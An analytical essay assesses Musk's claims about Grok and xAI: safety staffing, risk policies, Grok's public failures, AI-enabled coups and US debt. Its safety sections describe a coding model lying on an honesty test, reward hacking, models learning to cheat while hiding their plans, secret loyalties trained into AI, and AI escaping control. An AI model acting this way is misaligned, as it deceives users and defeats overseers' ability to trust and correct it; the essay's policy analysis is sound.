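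xAI could at least test a small version of Musk's theory. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave models different documents about the values they should have, followed by identical training, and found that the models could end up with different values. xAI could do the same with two copies of Grok, one that reads about understanding the universe and one that reads about caring for people. It could then give both copies problems in which the most informative experiment would hurt someone.

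## How xAI handles safety in practice

Musk's hopes for Grok depend on what xAI trains, tests and releases. Outsiders can't watch this work directly, but they can check who is in charge of safety, what limits the company has put in writing, whether it tests models before release, how it responds to failures, and what independent assessors find. No single check is enough, because a company can ignore a good policy or give its safety team no power.

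### Departures and anonymous accounts

Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led xAI's research and safety work, announced on 10 February, five days after the interview came out, that he was leaving. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counted two co-founders and at least six other researchers who had left within a few weeks. Norman Mu, who had led a safety team, also left. In a farewell post, he credited the team with xAI's first risk framework, model cards (reports of a model's test results) and rounds of safety training.

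Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Fortune (2026) reports that he also told staff some people suit a company's early stages better than its later ones.

Two former employees gave The Verge a different account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length. One of them called safety "a dead org at xAI" and said little review remained beyond basic filters for things like child sexual abuse material. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever", that engineers pushed changes straight to users, and that for a long time no human reviewed those changes. He thought Musk wanted a "more unhinged" model because Musk equates safety with censorship.

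Neither employee is named, so readers can't judge how much each of them saw or whether they had a grievance. Their accounts are good evidence that some staff found safety review badly lacking, but not of how widespread the problem was or how long it lasted. "Zero safety whatsoever" can't be literally true, since the other employee mentioned filters. Whether xAI had a safety team is easier to check. The organisation chart that Musk posted didn't show one, and in July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, also found no evidence of a meaningful one.

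A named engineer has since made a similar complaint. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim sued xAI in June. He alleges that he repeatedly warned his supervisors about safety and was fired in September 2025, before he could present his concerns to xAI's leaders. His claims are unproven, and he has a financial interest in winning, but the lawsuit allows xAI to respond and may force both sides to produce documents. If he is right, the problem began months before the February departures.

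### "Everyone's job is safety"

After Mowshowitz posted some of The Verge's quotations on X, Musk replied that xAI has no safety department because "everyone's job is safety". He called such departments fake and powerless, and said they exist to calm outsiders. He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams either, yet make the safest car and rocket.

Mowshowitz checked this and found that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and that SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. The SpaceX example clearly contradicts Musk. The Tesla example is weaker, because teams with that name usually deal with factory injuries and pollution rather than car design. Mowshowitz also asked four chatbots to name the safest car. Three, including Grok, picked Mazda, and the fourth picked Volvo. Chatbot answers are poor evidence of how safe a car is, and Teslas have earned top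 marks in official crash tests.

Musk is right that a safety team without power is useless. Mowshowitz agrees that everyone should care about safety, but says the same is true of security and recruitment, and companies still hire people to do those jobs. He also points out that Musk didn't answer the claim that engineers were releasing changes without review.

Tesla and SpaceX also have outside examiners. The US road safety regulator crash-tests cars and can order recalls, and NASA spent years reviewing SpaceX's Dragon capsule before putting astronauts on it. Grok had no comparable examiner when Musk wrote his reply. Even xAI's own policy assigns particular risks to designated "risk owners" rather than leaving safety to everyone.

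### A safety policy and the model that broke it

xAI (2025) published a draft risk framework in February 2025 and promised an update within three months. It took six. xAI issued the final version on 20 August.

Under that policy, xAI could release a model that was dishonest in up to half of its answers on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. This limit was lenient for a company that bases its whole approach to safety on seeking the truth. The following week, xAI broke it by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Drew also reported the violation in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

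xAI argued that the model was less capable of dangerous work than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The first reason has some force for risks such as weapons. The second is weak, because a coding model that lies about whether its program works is a standard example of reward hacking.

In the December 2025 version of its policy, xAI kept the honesty limit, required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and said staff could report breaches anonymously without retaliation. xAI (2026) then issued a new version, effective 30 June, without either numerical limit. The new policy requires risks to be "acceptable" but doesn't define the term or specify who decides. It also no longer promises staff protection from retaliation. However, it makes safety evaluation a condition of public release, requires a full risk assessment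 at least once a year, and covers the danger of AI manipulating people on a large scale.

A California law, SB 53, now requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. This makes the missing numbers matter more, because a company can hardly violate a limit it doesn't state. xAI may not have removed the numbers to avoid violating the law, since it kept them in the version it published just before the law took effect in January.

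xAI has also gone to court against other AI laws. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in March a judge refused to suspend a requirement to publish summaries of training data. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, notes that xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act in April. Musk himself had supported a tougher California safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

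### Tests before release

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. It said it had run tests internally, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, but users had to take its word for it. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated six weeks after the launch.

xAI has been more open since. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated the day of that model's launch, gives results for two versions. The version that reasons before answering complied with 7% of prohibited chat requests, compared with 5% for the other. On harmful tasks that required it to act as an agent, it complied 14% of the time, compared with 4%. None of these results breaks the 1-in-20 limit, which applied only to a separate set of biology and chemistry questions.

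xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, describes safety training as well as tests. Another AI model judges how bad Grok's behaviour is, and xAI lowers the reward accordingly. If the judge also reads Grok's written reasoning, xAI risks the result OpenAI reported in 2025, when a model learned to cheat without mentioning its plans.

It is hard to tell from the card whether Grok 4.20 met the honesty limit then in force, because xAI had modified the MASK test. xAI's later *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* list tests of honesty, flattery, child safety, self-harm, weapons and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards). The range is reasonable, but the June policy gives no pass mark for any of these tests.

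*Grok 4.20 Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, reports that Microsoft's evaluations found the model less safe than others the company had tested and offers. Microsoft makes money when customers use Grok, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the risks.

### Grok's public failures

| Date | What happened | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee changed them without asking |
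| May 2025 | Grok raised "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Someone made an unauthorised change to its instructions |
| July 2025 | Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X | An update brought back old instructions for 16 hours, and Grok echoed extremist posts by users |
| January 2026 | Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | Users had misused it |

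The first three failures involved the system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI gives Grok. In February, xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee, according to Fortune (2025). After the May incident, xAI promised to prevent unreviewed changes to the prompt and to have staff monitor Grok around the clock. The antisemitic posts appeared less than eight weeks later.

xAI blamed those posts on instructions given to Grok, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Musk regards politically correct answers as a form of lying, but telling Grok to avoid them didn't make it more truthful. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant" with users. xAI apologised and removed the instructions. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

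The images did more lasting harm. The Future of Life Institute cites one estimate of 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour over one day, and another of about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks. About 23,000 of those three million depicted children. The second estimate averages at least 8,900 images an hour, so the two are roughly consistent.

xAI first responded on 4 January by warning that it would punish users who made illegal content. On 15 January it said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Journalists then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X.

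Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. In March, three teenagers filed a class action alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material.

xAI can't plausibly blame this failure on a stray line in a prompt. Grok was doing what users asked, and a tester could have found the problem in minutes by uploading a photograph and asking Grok to undress the person in it.

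### Grades beside other developers

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's July index. Overall scores use the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0. The table leaves out the grades for information sharing, in which xAI got a D.

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
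| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F |

xAI fell from fourth place in the previous edition to seventh, and its overall grade fell from a D to an F. It did better than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on testing and written policy, but its F for current harms put it behind both. The reviewers called its limits "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected a failed test to a decision about release.

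The index relies mostly on public documents, so a company that is only secretive can be graded as negligent, and xAI didn't answer this year's survey. The evidence stops on 3 June, before xAI's new policy took effect. The institute also gives companies credit for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that it organised. But it is unlikely to be hostile to Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015. No company did well, and the highest grade on existential safety was a D+.

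The index also found that xAI had published some of Grok's system prompts but no full description of how Grok should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish one, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Musk has discussed a constitution for Grok, but mainly who shouldn't write it. Mowshowitz quotes his reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, who had offered to help. Musk objected that neither MacAskill nor Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character, has children, and said that people without children "lack a stake in the future". Askell answered that she cares about people who aren't related to her. Whoever wrote it, a constitution would let users compare Grok's behaviour with what xAI intended.

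### Musk's management method

In Patel's transcript, Musk says he runs several large companies at once by spending his time on the "limiting factor", whatever is holding a project back most. If something is going well, the people working on it rarely see him. He reviews most limiting factors every week, and Tesla's AI5 chip twice a week.

At these reviews, he hears from the engineers who work under his direct subordinates. He doesn't let them prepare, because he thinks he would otherwise get a flattering version. He remembers what each person said last time and judges whether the work is converging on a solution. He sets deadlines he thinks have an even chance of being met, and takes drastic action only when he believes a project will otherwise fail, as he did with the Starlink satellite team in 2018. He judges people by results, and says he loves those who deliver and hates those who don't.

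SpaceX's record is a strong argument for this method. Its first three Falcon 1 rockets failed, and the fourth reached orbit in 2008. Several Falcon 9 boosters crashed before one landed in 2015. An empty Dragon capsule exploded in a ground test in 2019, and another carried astronauts the next year. SpaceX could learn from these failures because they were obvious, killed nobody and left it able to build another rocket. Unprepared reviews can also help with safety by giving an engineer a chance to tell Musk about a fault that a manager would rather hide.

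xAI makes a similar argument for AI. In its December 2025 framework, xAI says that letting Grok answer in public on X, where staff can watch, helps it find risks faster. That is reasonable for a fault like the July 2025 posts, which everyone could see and xAI could correct. But fixing Grok's image editor doesn't remove the pictures already in circulation. Deception by a more capable model might not be visible at all, and there may be no second attempt if an AI escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon. xAI acknowledges in the same document that AI poses "unique challenges" compared with aerospace engineering, partly because nobody can foresee all the ways people will use a model.

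Mowshowitz thinks Musk's approach is "almost optimized to get us all killed in an AI context". He accepts that constant urgency and harsh judgement can get results, but says they exhaust people and discourage them from telling the boss the truth. He likes the unprepared reviews, though he doubts they can keep people honest for long.

The search for limiting factors also works differently in AI. When a rocket explodes, SpaceX has to stop flying until it finds the cause, so safety becomes the limiting factor without anyone having to argue for it. An AI company can still sell a model with a hidden flaw, so the safety test looks like the delay. Musk could correct this within his own method by enforcing the June policy's rule that evaluation comes before release. A failed safety test would then hold up the product, and he would want to hear about it every week.

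## Whether governments are the greatest danger from AI

In Patel's transcript, Musk says that "maybe the biggest danger of AI and robotics going wrong is government". He reasons that a government is just the biggest corporation, and the only one with a monopoly on violence, so people who distrust corporations should distrust governments more. He thinks that corporations have "better morality" than governments and that a government could use AI and robots to "suppress the population". His remedy is limited government, in which the president, Congress and the courts check one another.

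### Whether Grok may refuse an order

Musk was answering Patel's question about whether Grok should be able to refuse something the military wants. Patel then asked how Musk, as the person building the technology, would prevent repression, and Musk pointed to the US Constitution. Patel suggested that Musk write down what governments may not do with Optimus. Musk replied that it's hard to disobey a law that politicians can enforce. When Patel said that in practice the limits would come from Musk, Musk promised to do his best for humanity.

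Musk never said whether Grok may refuse an order, which uses he would forbid, or whether he would publish a rule. His point about the law is true, but it doesn't answer Patel's question, because armed forces usually get AI through contracts, which a company can legally turn down.

In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian government request to switch on Starlink around Sevastopol for an attack on the Russian fleet. He later said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in an act of war. There are arguments for and against the decision, but Musk made it himself, and Ukraine had no published rule to plan around.

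### Three dangers compared

| | A state uses AI for repression | A company or person gains the power of a state | AI escapes human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Police, armies, prisons and legal access to data | Advanced models, data centres and satellites, but no army yet | Hacking, persuasion and whatever machines it can reach |
| Motive | Staying in power, or fear of enemies | Profit, ambition or a belief in ruling better | Goals that training produced by accident |
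| Existing checks | Courts, elections and officials who refuse orders, though dictatorships have few of these | Governments, competitors, shareholders and staff | Testing, monitoring and shutdown, which may work less well as AI improves |
| Historical record | Tens of millions of deaths in the twentieth century | Rare, but sometimes terrible | No AI has ever taken power |

The historical record is Musk's best evidence. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 169 million people outside battle between 1900 and 1987. Many scholars think his total is too high, but Stalin, Hitler and Mao alone were responsible for tens of millions of deaths.

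The historical record doesn't show that corporations are more moral than governments. The East India Company ruled much of India with a private army of around 200,000 soldiers. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo as his personal property, and forced labour there contributed to the deaths of millions. Musk could fairly reply that both had acquired a monopoly on violence and were really governments, but this suggests that companies mostly behave better because they lack armies. Governments also took India from the company and the Congo from the king.

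This is a problem for Musk's remedy if "limited government" means weak government. Dividing power between courts, legislators and a president makes repression harder, but taking away the state's power to regulate companies would remove the main check on anyone trying to build a private army.

### What robots would change

*AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, explains why robots would make repression easier. According to its summary, even dictators depend on other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet Union, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. Robots that obeyed one commander would carry out such an order.

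*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help people seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people then adopt. A few people could also keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons. The report is about AI that surpasses the top human experts in such fields. Forethought, which published it, considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely to attempt a coup. Musk's warning covers heads of state and military officials but not the leaders of AI projects, a group that includes him.

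In *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Wiblin (2025) discusses three routes with Davidson. Officers could turn an automated army against the government, an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances, or a private group could build its own robot forces. Only the third route would begin outside the state. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* adds that AI with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos could let a small group disrupt vital infrastructure at a critical moment, so the group might not need overwhelming force.

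Rulers also need workers. 80,000 Hours argues that industrial countries needed educated citizens to stay competitive, which helped democracy spread, and that advanced AI could reverse this. A government that got its revenue from robots would have less reason to fear a strike.

Surveillance needs much less advanced technology. Suppose a government could collect 10,000 words a day of messages and conversation from each of 340 million Americans. Reading it all would take about 28 million people working eight hours a day. At ten cents per million tokens, a price some small models have already reached, AI could read it for about $160 million a year. But if it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, officials would have to sort through 340,000 false alarms a day.

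China has already automated part of this work. Leaked documents show that in one week of June 2017, a police data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and put 706 in criminal detention. Moscow police used facial recognition to find and arrest a man who had protested alone on the metro in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that this violated his rights. In both places, software helped choose the targets, but people still made the arrests.

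### Two of Musk's beliefs that don't fit together

Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the claim about government "does not make sense in the same world" as a belief that AI will take over. Musk believes humans can't control a vastly more intelligent AI. If he is right, a government can't control it either, and the AI itself is the larger danger.

Musk could answer that the two dangers come at different times. He forecasts that AI will surpass humanity in five or six years. Until then, it might be strong enough to help a dictator but still weak enough to obey one. That would make government the earlier danger, though not necessarily the bigger one. People have overthrown many dictatorships, but they might never regain control from a superintelligent AI.

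An AI-enabled coup could also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone using AI to seize power has to trust it with that power, and can't easily use humans to keep it under control. A misaligned AI could then take over. Preventing coups would therefore also help prevent AI takeover, which is a good reason to take Musk's warning seriously even if he has ranked the dangers wrongly.

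### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Patel's question was already a practical one when the interview came out. Four weeks earlier, on 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military use but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law wasn't written for surveillance by AI and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control.

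The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

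The government reasonably argues that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how the military fights. A Pentagon spokesman said the Pentagon had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, WFMD reported. According to Lawfare, the government also worries that undisclosed guardrails reflecting a company's private morality could endanger troops and civilians.

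But that is a reason to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had gone much further by unlawfully punishing the company for criticising it. She set aside one of the two designations.

The other designation rests on a broader law and is still in force. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between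 agreeing to Hegseth's demands and being labelled a threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Patel joined a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

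The dispute supports Musk's fear of government more than his confidence in the remedy, because courts restrained the executive slowly and only in part. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected to have moved all classified AI work off the company's models by that month, so a company that wins in court two years later may already have lost the customer.

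Anthropic's limits were also weaker than the argument about them suggests. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the military used Claude. A contract does little to stop a leader willing to break the law, but a model trained to refuse might. The Pentagon seems to want a model that rarely refuses. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that it sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Publishing in advance a short list of what the model will refuse would meet much of the objection to hidden guardrails and still leave some protection against illegal orders.

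### xAI's own terms

xAI was one of four companies that the Pentagon chose in July 2025 to develop AI for national security, along with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Grok joined the department's GenAI.mil portal on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Hegseth's memo requires the "any lawful use" clause in all such contracts, so xAI has presumably accepted it. He also told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns.

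If xAI has accepted the clause, Musk is supplying AI to government, the institution he calls maybe the biggest danger, on terms that let the law set the limits on its use. That is consistent with what he told Patel about relying on the Constitution. But legal limits would be a poor safeguard against a government that changes the law or decides for itself what is lawful.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers, so that no single company can build a hidden loyalty into all of it. But this doesn't protect citizens from the state if every supplier accepts the same terms. Having several suppliers also made it easier for the Pentagon to expel the one that refused its terms. A limit on how the state uses AI would hold only if enough companies insisted on it or Congress wrote it into law.

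### One owner

Patel told Musk that SpaceX is already "the necessary contractor" for some satellites, and that his companies could come to play the same role in other industries. A reader commenting under Zvi's review lists launch, communications, robots, AI, chips and energy, and concludes that Musk is building towards sole control of civilisation after humans. The commenter has no evidence of such a plan, and much of the list doesn't exist yet. TeraFab has produced no chips, and xAI rents computing power to rivals with better models. But if Musk's plans worked, one man would control the rockets, the satellites, the AI and an enormous number of robots.

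In October 2025, Musk told Tesla's investors that he wouldn't be comfortable building a "robot army" without "a strong influence" over it. He said he was worried that shareholders might remove him, and that he wanted enough votes for influence but not so many that they couldn't fire him if he went insane. That would leave a check on his power at Tesla, but at SpaceX he holds most of the votes.

The government has already found out how hard SpaceX is to replace. During a quarrel in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts, and Musk said SpaceX would start decommissioning Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours. Officials who reviewed SpaceX's contracts reportedly concluded that they couldn't cancel most of them. The Space Force is trying to reduce its dependence on SpaceX.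 In 2025 it divided 54 future launches among three companies, though SpaceX still got 28.

Musk is therefore in a much stronger position than Amodei to refuse an order to help with repression, because the Pentagon could replace Claude within months. The same position would let him pressure an elected government for his own reasons, and the public would have to trust him to distinguish a justified refusal from a self-interested one.

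A published policy would help with that, and so would outside audits of Grok and Optimus for secret loyalties. Grok's February 2025 instructions, which shielded Musk from criticism, were a crude example of such a loyalty. Users found them by getting Grok to reveal them, but a loyalty that came from training would be much harder to find.

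## Whether only AI can solve the US debt, and what DOGE saved

Musk said AI and robots would bring double-digit economic growth within a few years. Patel asked what the point of the DOGE cuts had been if the economy was about to grow so much. Musk answered that he had hoped to slow "the bankruptcy of the United States" until AI and robots arrived. In Patel's transcript, Musk says "We are 1000% going to go bankrupt as a country" without them, and "Nothing else will solve the national debt."

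He gave no date and didn't say what he meant by bankruptcy. His figures for interest and military spending are easier to check.

### Interest, defence and the size of the debt

Musk said that interest on the US debt costs over a trillion dollars a year, more than the military budget. That is roughly right. Net interest was $970 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the American Action Forum. Defence spending that year was $893 billion, according to *By the Numbers* (2026) from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's non-partisan budget agency. Net interest reached $1.05 trillion in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, according to *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* (Ma, 2026). Defence spending could exceed interest again for a while if Congress approves the $1.5 trillion military budget President Trump wants.

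The debt was about $38.5 trillion when Musk spoke, according to Fortune (2026). By 27 November it had reached $40.82 trillion (EconoTimes, *US federal debt reaches $40.82 trillion on Nov. 27, Treasury says*, 2026). Parts of the government owe $7.82 trillion of this to each other. Economists mostly look at the other $33 trillion, the debt held by the public, which is about equal to a year's GDP.

### What bankruptcy could mean

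A company goes bankrupt when it can't pay its creditors and a court divides up what is left. No court can do that to the United States, and the government owes dollars, which the Federal Reserve can create. Musk himself said a few minutes later that American states have to stay roughly within their budgets "or they go bankrupt", but that the federal government "just prints more money".

A government that borrows in its own currency can still get into serious trouble. It can choose to default, as Russia did on its rouble bonds in 1998, and the US could default if Congress refused to raise the legal limit on borrowing. It can let inflation reduce the real value of its debt, at savers' expense. Or lenders can demand such high interest rates that the government has to raise taxes or cut spending quickly.

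None of these is certain at any particular level of debt. Japan's government owes more than 200% of GDP and hasn't defaulted. American debt held by the public fell from 106% of GDP in 1946 to below 25% by 1974, thanks to growth, inflation and low interest rates, which the government held down for years after the war. Musk is right that the present course can't continue forever, and official forecasters agree. Brookings cites projections in which the debt reaches 175% of GDP by 2056 and keeps rising. Those projections are a good reason to worry, but they don't make bankruptcy "1000%" certain.

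### The debt equation

One equation describes how the debt grows compared with the economy:

next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + nominal growth) + primary deficit

The debt ratio is debt as a share of GDP. Nominal growth includes inflation, and the interest rate is the average on all existing debt. The primary deficit is government spending excluding interest, minus revenue, also as a share of GDP.

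Suppose debt is 100% of GDP, the interest rate is 3.4% and the primary deficit is 2.5% of GDP. For the ratio to stay at 100%, the existing debt plus interest has to equal 97.5% of the next year's GDP, because the deficit adds the other 2.5%. Dividing 1.034 by 0.975 gives 1.061, so the economy has to grow by about 6% a year before adjusting for inflation, or about 4% in real terms if inflation is 2%.

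CBO's February forecast gives a similar answer. It projected debt of 100.6% of GDP in 2026 and a primary deficit of 2.3% of GDP in 2027. Its dollar figures imply an interest rate of 3.45% and nominal growth of 4.4%. With these numbers, the equation gives a debt ratio of 102.0% in 2027, almost the same as CBO's projection of 102.1%. Nominal growth would have to be 5.9% to hold the ratio steady.

CBO's forecast is already out of date because it assumed tariff revenue that largely disappeared when the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs on 20 February. Fortune (2026) reports that this left 2026 tariff collections about $250 billion below the forecast. Based on the final figures for the year, the primary deficit was about $940 billion, or 2.9% of GDP. Offsetting it would take nominal growth of about 6.6%. The economy grew by about 6% in nominal terms, but only 2 points of that were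 real growth and the rest was inflation.

Interest rates have risen too. The ten-year Treasury yield is above 5%, while CBO had expected 4.1% this year. Existing bonds keep their old rates until they mature, but Ma reports that more than $10 trillion of debt comes due within 12 months. Each extra percentage point of interest on $10 trillion costs $100 billion a year. The table shows the nominal growth needed to hold debt at 100% of GDP.

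| Average interest rate | No primary deficit | Primary deficit of 1% | 2.5% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 3.4% | 4.4% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| 4% | 4.0% | 5.1% | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 6.1% | 7.7% | 8.2% |

These figures understate how much growth would help in one respect, because they hold the primary deficit fixed. Faster growth raises tax revenue, but much government spending doesn't rise with it. If real growth were 3% a year instead of CBO's 1.8%, GDP would be about 12% higher after ten years. The extra revenue would be roughly 2% of GDP, enough to close nearly all of the primary deficit in CBO's forecast.

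That is why Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent can say that "with 3% growth, we grow our way out of this". Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Can We “Grow Our Way” Out of Debt?*, agree that the ratio roughly stabilises at that rate, but note that the United States has reached 3% in only five calendar years since 2000. Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, reports that CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, thinks growth alone would have to reach 5–6%, which he called "probably not plausible". That range is close to the table's if he meant nominal growth, but a much harder target than Bessent's if he meant real growth.

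The double-digit growth Musk predicts would be far more than enough. With 10% real growth and 2% inflation, a debt ratio of 100% would fall by more than 5 points in the first year, and faster after that as revenue rose. Whether robots can deliver such growth is a separate question. Musk also predicts falling prices, which would make existing debt harder to repay.

### How much AI might help

CBO expects far less from AI than Musk does. It assumes that AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, as Lawder and Cowan reported for Reuters. That would add a total of about $2.3 trillion to GDP over ten years. Federal taxes take about 17.5% of GDP, so the government would collect roughly $400 billion more. CBO expects the debt to grow by about $25 trillion over the same period.

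The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, reached almost the same number in September 2025. It combined estimates of which jobs AI can affect with studies of how much labour AI saves, starting at about 25% of labour costs on the affected tasks and rising to 40%. It projected that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and reduce deficits by $400 billion over ten years. The boost to growth peaks in the early 2030s and then fades, because the model assumes that businesses adopt AI once and that AI doesn't keep inventing better versions of itself.

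Economists at Brookings estimated in 2024 that higher productivity and better, cheaper health care could cut the annual deficit by as much as 1.5% of GDP by 2044. Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026) works through four newer scenarios, which also cover interest rates, death rates and the size of the labour force. If people live longer, the government pays more in pensions. Interest rates could rise because companies borrow heavily to build data centres and power plants, and because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. If AI raised growth and the interest rate by the same amount, the first part of the debt equation would hardly change, and only the extra tax revenue would help.

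That revenue depends on who earns the extra income. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. Suppose the government collects 25% of wages and 15% of profits. If AI moved 5% of GDP from wages to profits, the government would lose revenue equal to 0.5% of GDP a year. The extra growth that CBO expects from AI would bring in less than 0.2% of GDP in 2036. Congress could raise taxes on profits, but then part of the solution would be a tax increase rather than AI.

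Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, and two colleagues modelled four scenarios for AI's effect on the economy, ranging from broad productivity gains to major, permanent job losses. Elmendorf told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress addressing how AI would affect taxes and spending.

Musk can fairly object that all these forecasts treat AI as an ordinary technology. If he is right that AI will be able to do anything a person can do at a computer, estimates based on the tools of 2024 and 2025 will be far too low. But his argument then depends entirely on his growth forecast. Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, argues that even the optimists aren't forecasting the growth the government needs. Musk is, but a government that relied on his forecast would be in a much worse position if the growth came ten years late.

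### Taxes and spending cuts

Musk said both that AI and robots are the only thing that "could" solve the debt and that nothing else "will". But tax increases and spending cuts could also solve it. In CBO's forecast for the mid-2030s, the interest rate and nominal growth are both about 4%, so the debt ratio would hold steady if the primary deficit were close to zero. Eliminating the 2026 primary deficit would take measures worth about 2.9% of GDP.

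CBO regularly publishes estimates of what particular measures would save. Three from its December 2024 list show the scale.

| Measure | Saving over ten years | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A 5% value-added tax on most goods and services | about $3.4 trillion | 0.9% |
| A smaller defence budget | about $960 billion | 0.3% |
| Lower payments to private Medicare plans | about $490 billion | 0.1% |

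Together they would close almost half of the gap. The EU requires its members to charge a standard VAT rate of at least 15%. If revenue rose in proportion, a 15% VAT in the United States would raise about 2.8% of GDP, nearly enough to close the gap by itself. It would not require any new technology, but it would raise prices and fall heavily on poorer households unless Congress compensated them.

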